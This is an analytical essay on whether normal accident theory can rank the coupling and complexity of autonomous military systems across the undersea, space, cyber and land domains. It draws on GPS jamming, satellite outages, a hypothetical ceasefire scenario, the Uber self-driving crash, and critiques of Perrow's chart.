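In December 2024, the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost satellite navigation near Grozny and could not land. Russian air defences, which were firing at Ukrainian drones, then damaged the aircraft, and it crashed. GPS jamming probably mattered because it kept the airliner longer in an area under fire. Jamming and air defence fire each made some sense against drones, but together they killed people on an airliner. A headline on RNTF's website attributes 38 deaths, apparently those from this crash, to GPS jamming, which puts too much weight on the jamming.

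Jamming also makes guided weapons less effective. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Spent Decades and Billions Hardening GPS* (2026) cites research, quoted by the GAO, in which jamming in eastern Ukraine cut the effectiveness of one type of munition by as much as 80%. With an 80% reduction, gunners would need about five times as many rounds for the same result, and the rounds that miss could hit something else.

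The least visible use of GPS is timing. Many networks set their clocks by it, and one common type of mobile network needs its stations to agree to within about 1.5 millionths of a second. If the signal fails, a clock that drifts by one part in ten billion uses up that allowance in about four hours, while one that is ten times better lasts about 42 hours. Operators that pay for better clocks therefore have more slack. In January 2016, an accidental error during the retirement of an old satellite made many GPS satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by about 13 millionths of a second. Navigation kept working, but telecoms companies spent hours dealing with alarms.

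### The wait for secure receivers

The American remedy is M-code, a military GPS signal that is harder to jam or fake. The first satellite able to send it has been in orbit since 2005, but most weapons and vehicles lack receivers for it. The GAO's *Precision Navigation Systems*, published in October, reviews the delays. According to SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026), the receivers will not be fully deployed until 2049 or later.

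Some parts are further along. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports that a first version completed testing on the Gray Eagle drone in September 2025. An officer told Breaking Defense (2026) in July that the aviation receivers had been developed and were undergoing operational checks. But the GAO has said there could be up to a million receivers, so even good ones will take a long time to reach everyone.

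Efforts to replace the ground system that controls the satellites have gone worse. Bureaucracy Times reports that the government had spent about $6.27 billion on a replacement by January 2026 and cancelled it three months later, after testing uncovered problems that could have put the existing military and civilian service at risk. Because the whole constellation needs a single control system, a bad replacement could have harmed every user at once. Continuing to upgrade the old system was probably the better choice.

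The GAO recommends that the Army, Navy and Air Force each look for navigation projects to consolidate, and RNTF's *GAO Dings DOD on PNT Leadership... Again* (2026) reports that the Pentagon agreed. Consolidation should reduce waste and delay, but it would also put the same receiver, with the same flaws, into more machines. Keeping the services' receivers separate gives only limited protection, since they all depend on the same satellites. A second navigation method that needs no satellite, such as matching the terrain below to a map, protects against much more.

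### What decides whether coupling tightens or loosens

A fallback loosens coupling only if the same fault does not disable it too. A unit that loses Starlink may turn to the mobile network, whose masts may rely on GPS for timing, so an enemy who also jams GPS could cut off both. Such dependencies are hard to find in documents, and switching off the shared service during an exercise would reveal more of them than a survey of suppliers.

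The fallback also has to work when every robot uses it at once. Suppose a local radio relay carries 20 megabits a second and each robot's video needs five. If an outage moves 12 robots to the relay together, eight get no video, or all 12 get video too poor to steer by. Tests with one robot would miss this problem because the relay has enough capacity when only one satellite link fails.

People also have to know the older method. For example, in spring 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month because the airport's approaches relied on GPS and interference kept preventing landings. It resumed them after the airport introduced an approach that used ground-based radio beacons. The interference continued, but it no longer prevented aircraft from landing.

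When no fallback works, the result depends on what designers programmed the machine to do.

| Programmed response | What happens when a whole fleet loses contact |
| --- | --- |
| Stop and wait | work halts everywhere, but mistakes do not add up if the machines can wait safely |
| Return to base | machines may crowd the same road or harbour, and an enemy can follow them |
| Continue the mission | work goes on, but nobody can correct orders that events have overtaken |
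| Switch to a local link | units carry on separately, as long as the link has enough capacity |

Any of these responses can be right for a single machine, but identical machines will all do the same thing in the same minute, just as commanders lose sight of them. An army might do better to vary the response by task, so that empty robots stop, those carrying casualties return, and armed ones lose permission to fire.

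### One outage and a stale order

Suppose a navy has an armed undersea vehicle waiting near a strait. It raises a mast for ten minutes every midnight, and each successful contact renews its permission to attack for 48 hours. Then a ceasefire and a software failure occur on the same evening.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Monday, 00:00 | the vehicle makes contact, and its permission now lasts until Wednesday, 00:00 |
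| Monday, 18:00 | the two governments agree a ceasefire, and the navy sends a recall for delivery at the next contact |
| Monday, 23:00 | the satellite network's software fails |
| Tuesday, 00:00 | the vehicle raises its mast, finds no signal and dives |
| Tuesday, 01:30 | the network recovers |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | a warship enters the strait and the vehicle attacks it, 20 hours after the ceasefire |

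In this scenario, an outage of two and a half hours, as long as Starlink's in July 2025, delays the vehicle's recall by a full day, although nothing on the vehicle has broken. The warship's government would see an attack during a ceasefire, and the navy that launched the vehicle might truthfully deny having ordered it.

A random outage of this length has about a one in ten chance of covering a vehicle's brief daily contact. The extra delay averages two and a half hours across many vehicles, because nine in ten have no extra delay and the tenth is delayed by a day. If a navy had 20 such vehicles and spread their contacts evenly over the day, about two would miss the recall. If all 20 made contact at midnight, an outage would usually affect none of them and occasionally all of them.

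Either of two small changes would have prevented this outcome. If the vehicle had tried again at 03:00, it would have received the recall 11 hours before the warship arrived, though raising its mast a second time would have given an enemy another chance to see it. If each contact had renewed the permission for only 25 hours, the vehicle would have been harmless from 01:00 on Tuesday, but an enemy could then disarm it by blocking a single contact. A deliberate attack might well block navigation signals too. The vehicle would then also miss its position fix and might patrol outside its assigned area.

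On land, the harm from the same outage could depend on what a robot is designed to do when it loses contact. Suppose a robot carrying explosives sets off towards a trench 15 kilometres away just as the network fails, and friendly troops capture the trench half an hour later. If the robot stops when it loses contact, it stays near the start of its route until the link returns and its operator cancels the attack. If its designers wanted it to finish missions under jamming, it continues at ten kilometres an hour and reaches the trench after an hour and a half, an hour before the link returns.

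## Whether a whole domain can be placed on the chart

Two ground robots of the same model may differ in a single setting, so that one stops when it loses contact and the other carries on. A chart with one point for "land" would put them in the same place.

The argument for ranking whole domains anyway has three steps:

1. A domain's physics fixes latency and tempo.
2. Latency and tempo fix coupling.
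3. Systems in the same domain are therefore coupled about equally, so one can rank the domains.

Physics sets a minimum for latency, since no design will get a useful radio signal through a kilometre of seawater. But how long an undersea vehicle waits for a message also depends on how often its navy allows contact. Physics constrains tempo even less than latency. The worms Slammer and Code Red spread across the same internet, but the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled about 260 times as fast.

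Latency and tempo also cover only a small part of coupling, so even a slow debris cascade can be tightly coupled. They do not measure complexity either, so even a sound version of the argument would place a system on only one of the chart's two axes.

Systems within a domain can also differ more than the domains do:

| Domain | Loosely coupled example | Tightly coupled example |
| --- | --- | --- |
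| Undersea | a survey glider that drifts off its route | a torpedo that circles back towards its own submarine |
| Space | a satellite that keeps its station and can correct a poor burn with another | an interceptor that must fire within seconds |
| Cyber | an update that a company releases in stages | a program that spreads by itself |
| Land | a supply robot that stops when it loses its link | a robot's machine gun firing without an operator |

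Whether the sea or cyberspace appears more tightly coupled depends on the systems compared. The torpedo that sank *Tang* hit within seconds, while Code Red took hours to spread, so in that comparison the sea is more tightly coupled. Comparing an undersea glider with the Slammer worm gives the opposite order.

An analyst could instead rank the domains by their averages, but would have to choose weights. If every satellite counts equally, the average for space mostly describes Starlink. If systems are weighted by the damage they could do, a few interceptors might outweigh thousands of internet satellites.

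### One second of software

A civilian accident shows how far a design choice can move a system on the chart. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reports that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her, and each time it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

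The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A function meant to prevent needless hard braking then held back any response for one second, so the operator heard an alarm only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber assumed the operator would brake hard once a crash was imminent, so it did not design the software to do so. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever the self-driving system was on.

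The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour (63 kilometres an hour) and was about 21 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Immediate braking at seven metres per second squared would have slowed it to about 12 kilometres an hour by the time it reached her. After the one-second delay, the same braking would have slowed it only to about 57 kilometres an hour. Earlier braking might even have prevented the collision, since police calculated that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car.

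The road, the car and its speed are the same in both calculations. Uber added the delay because a car that brakes hard at every false alarm is also dangerous, but the delay used up nearly all the remaining time. Fallback rules and staged releases can move a system toward looser coupling, as CrowdStrike's switch to staged releases did after its faulty update.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes air traffic control as a system that its designers deliberately made loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The paper adds that spacecraft designers also use conservative, loosely coupled designs, although Perrow put space missions in the dangerous quadrant.

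Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, similarly says that owners can make a risky system less vulnerable by splitting it into units joined by monitored links, though this is less efficient. He also wanted outsiders to have a bigger part in accident investigations. In his view, secret organisations that gather intelligence and run covert operations are especially vulnerable to complexity and the least likely to make such changes. A navy that hides its undersea vehicles from everyone may have the same problem.

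The domain still matters, because it limits what designers can do. Leveson and colleagues distinguish the natural process a system controls from the machinery people build around it. All nuclear plants depend on the same reactions, but their designs can differ in complexity and coupling. Likewise, nobody can pause a satellite's orbit, but people choose how many satellites share that orbit and whether their operators exchange forecasts. An analyst who knows the domain can tell which safeguards are impossible or expensive, but that isn't enough to place the whole domain on the chart.

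### Are the terms too loose?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents and defines its terms too poorly to establish which ones. He also thinks the theory is wrong in some crucial respects and of little use for policy. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) goes further and argues that Three Mile Island, the theory's standard example, does not fit it. He attributes the accident to management failures of a kind that often involve poor communication. The delayed memo about the earlier incident in Ohio is good evidence for his view.

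That memo is strong evidence that the accident was not inevitable, but the plant's misleading instruments and lack of a safe stop may still have contributed to it. The chart depends only on the weaker claim that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely and harder to stop.

Leveson and colleagues accept the weaker claim but think Perrow's chart is a poor guide to it, because he defined his terms vaguely and classified whole industries as if every plant in them were alike. Their best evidence is a footnote in which Perrow concedes a "possible circularity": he may have judged coupling and complexity partly from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents. If he did, the chart cannot count as a prediction of those accidents. The same could easily happen with domains, since anyone who has just read about Slammer and NotPetya will expect to find cyberspace tightly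 coupled.

They also object that the chart compares different kinds of hazard. A bakery and a refinery both transform materials, but only the refinery can release a toxic cloud, so anyone comparing the likelihood of accidents has to specify the type of accident. This objection applies strongly to the four domains, because losing a glider, filling an orbit with debris and shooting a surrendering soldier have no common unit of harm.

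Their comparison with accident records is less convincing. They point out that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years, although Perrow put nuclear weapons in the worst quadrant. But if accidents happen at random, 60 years without one is statistically compatible with a rate of up to one every 20 years. They also point out that oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, although Perrow rated manufacturing as fairly safe. But he put chemical plants in the worst quadrant too, so accidents at those plants support him.

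Perrow's defenders can always give that kind of answer, which is both a strength and a weakness of the theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a past record without a normal accident, however long, does not rule out a future one. Such a record therefore cannot refute the claim that accidents are inevitable. It is much easier to test a claim about rates, such as that complex and tightly coupled plants have more accidents than other plants.

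Berniker (2012), in *Complex Systems Failure*, defends the theory on different grounds. He argues that a complex technical system can fail in vastly more ways than human error can explain, and in more ways than any organisation could comprehend. This seems right for large software systems, but it is true of so many systems that it can't be used to tell which is closest to the dangerous quadrant.

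### Measuring refineries

According to Sammarco (2003), in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems*, only one researcher had by then turned Perrow's terms into numbers. Frederick Wolf studied 36 petroleum refineries over the years 1992 to 1997. He modelled each refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where staff monitor and control parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. His index of complexity is the largest number of states the plant could be in:

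> complexity = Q₁ × Q₂ × Q₃ × …

Each Q is the number of states one parameter can take, and the index is the product of the Qs for every parameter at every point in the plant. Suppose a very small plant has two units with three monitoring points each, and staff track flow and pressure at each point as low, normal or high. That makes 12 parameters with three states each, so the index is 3¹², or 531,441. One more monitoring point would multiply it by nine.

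Wolf judged coupling by the type of process. He rated continuous processes as tightly coupled because they run in a fixed order with little slack, and batch and semi-continuous processes as looser. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous materials. Wolf's paper, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), notes that there had been very few tests of the theory since Perrow's book appeared in 1984.

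This is the best quantitative support the theory has, but Sammarco points out that the index applies only to refineries and that the coupling score is coarse, since one label covers a plant's whole process. The index also grows with the size of the plant. A larger refinery has more valves that can leak, so it could have more releases even if surprising interactions caused none of them. A stronger test would compare plants of the same size and count accidents with several interacting causes separately from simple leaks.

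A later study, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the physics of the process. It covered 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997 and found that a plant's resources were related to how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. A relationship that strong would appear by chance in about 1 in 100 such studies if none existed. An army that cuts its stock of spare robots tightens coupling in much the same way, even if the robots' software stays the same.

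In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco tried to measure complexity in computer systems. He had 32 people operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting system. Five of the 15 complexity measures he calculated from diagrams of the system's requirements correlated with people's ratings of how predictable, observable and usable it was. The ratings fell as complexity rose.

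The result supports Perrow's idea that complexity makes a system harder to understand, but the test is only indirect evidence about weapons. Sammarco accepted correlations as low as 0.25, which explain only about 6% of the variation. He measured people's impressions, not accidents, and his measures covered complexity but not coupling.

Both researchers succeeded by comparing similar systems. One could probably do the same with a group of undersea vehicles, or with several companies' collision-avoidance software, but nobody has a scale for comparing the complexity of the vehicles with that of the software.

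### Organisations that handle danger well

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied what organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents have in common, including air traffic control and two US aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described these common features as a set of habits, which Berniker summarises. Staff worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to front-line work, practise improvising, and defer to whoever knows most instead of whoever ranks highest.

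On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Dulac and colleagues note that this decision is fairly simple, and that junior sailors can call off a landing but not authorise one. The rule works because an aircraft that does not land can usually go round again or divert. Letting every operator stop a robot carrying a casualty would be harder to justify, because stopping it could itself cause a death.

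Dulac and colleagues have two larger objections to this research. First, it counts as highly reliable any organisation that could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not, and it is hard to think of an organisation that fails this standard. Second, the systems it covered were loosely coupled, particularly in peacetime, when a carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. In war, a carrier has to weigh safety against the mission. Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war, so they rely on individual cases, such as that of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

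They also warn against confusing reliability with safety. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts worked as intended. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines, as its designers had specified. Better discipline among operators would not have helped, because the crash resulted from the interaction between two working parts.

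*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) describes how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile this research with Perrow's theory. An organisation may begin with good procedures and well-trained staff. Over the years, people find quicker ways to do their own jobs, and practice drifts away from the written rules. This does little harm while each group works separately, but an emergency may require the groups to coordinate closely when they are no longer ready to.

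The same could happen to the crews of undersea vehicles. If they spend ten quiet years bringing a vehicle to the surface whenever it has a fault, they will have a good safety record but little practice at managing a fault when surfacing is forbidden, so their record would be weak evidence of how they would perform in a crisis.

### Decisions made years before launch

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, thinks that normal accident theory and high-reliability research both look too late. They concentrate on what happens after an armed force starts using a system, although the most important safety decisions often come when a contractor is designing the software. American military software has typically gone through a "waterfall" process, in which contractors write requirements, then design, build and test in that order. Users have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. Ding examines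 four cases:

| Case | What happened | What Ding emphasises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | the ship shot down an airliner, killing 290 people | the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer had fought for this |
| Patriot, 2003 | three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq | developers left known problems with recognising aircraft for operators to handle |
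| *John S. McCain*, 2017 | the destroyer hit a tanker, killing ten sailors | its touch-screen steering was confusing, and the Navy had not consulted its own specialists in human factors |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | planning software coped with 2,627 flights | developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours |

The *Vincennes* crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. One possible explanation closely fits Perrow's kind of accident. The ship's Aegis combat system may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on the wrong aircraft. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen this and included an alert. They probably should have, but after almost any accident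 one can name a feature that would have prevented it.

The *John S. McCain* case is harder to reconcile with Perrow's theory. Sailors regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident, and the captain often used a backup mode that removed some built-in safeguards, partly because he did not understand the automatic functions. These problems were visible and familiar to the people who used the system every day.

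Three accidents and one success cannot show how much the waterfall process raises the risk. If most military software came from that process, most accidents would involve it whether or not it caused them. Ding cautions that the Kabul software was proven in only one operation, and that continuous updating may not suit nuclear command and control. The CrowdStrike outage also shows that a company can update its software often and still send a bad file to everyone at once. The case for involving users early seems much stronger than the case for releasing software quickly.

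Ding's most important point for the chart is that the way software is developed can itself make systems complex and tightly coupled. A system's position then depends partly on a contract officials signed years earlier, so two undersea vehicles of the same size could belong in different quadrants.

The accounts of high-reliability researchers and Ding suggest different rankings of the four domains, though neither has ranked them explicitly. High-reliability researchers would probably rank cyberspace as the most dangerous, because thousands of organisations run the same software without shared training or procedures. They might rank the sea as safer, since researchers have praised the safety record of the US Navy's submarine force, although that record depends on experienced people on board.

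The sea could well be the domain closest to danger on Ding's account, because a navy that orders large vehicles from contractors gets little feedback from craft it can barely observe. SpaceX, by contrast, operates the satellites it programs, and the Ukrainian robot unit near Kharkiv writes its own software. Both rankings are guesses, but they show that the order of the domains depends heavily on which cause of accidents the analyst considers most important.

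### What a placement should specify

A placement is defensible only if it specifies the system, its mission, and whether it is operating in peacetime or a crisis, and if each criterion is scored separately. Williams similarly rates AI systems on the time delay, what people can observe, how attentive they are, and whether they can correct a mistake, separately from coupling and complexity. The table does this for one hypothetical undersea vehicle that can carry weapons.

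| Criterion | Seabed survey in peacetime | Armed wait near a strait in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time left for a person to decide | usually hours | often none once a ship approaches |
| What operators can see | position and faults at frequent contacts | almost nothing between brief contacts |
| Safe stop | surface and wait for recovery | hold fire, if it recognises its mistake |
| Slack and substitutes | another vehicle can repeat the survey | the navy may have no other vehicle in place |
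| Faults shared with other vehicles | several surveys fail | several vehicles attack the wrong ships |
| Whether people can undo the harm | usually | not if a ship sinks |

The hull, the motor and the seawater are the same in both columns, so all the differences come from the mission and the crisis. Plotting undersea vehicles as a single point would hide those differences.

Adding the scores together would also hide a serious weakness on a single criterion. Suppose assessors give each of the six criteria up to five points, with five the safest. A vehicle that gets four on everything has 24 points, and so does one that gets five on four criteria, four on another and zero for its safe stop. The second vehicle may be far more dangerous, because high scores elsewhere don't make up for being unable to stop safely.

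To avoid the circularity that Perrow admitted, two people should score the system independently, without seeing its accident record. If they disagree widely about a criterion, Hopkins's complaint applies to it, and they need a better definition before they compare anything. They should also score the system again after a major software update or a change in orders, since either can alter the scores without changing how the vehicle looks.
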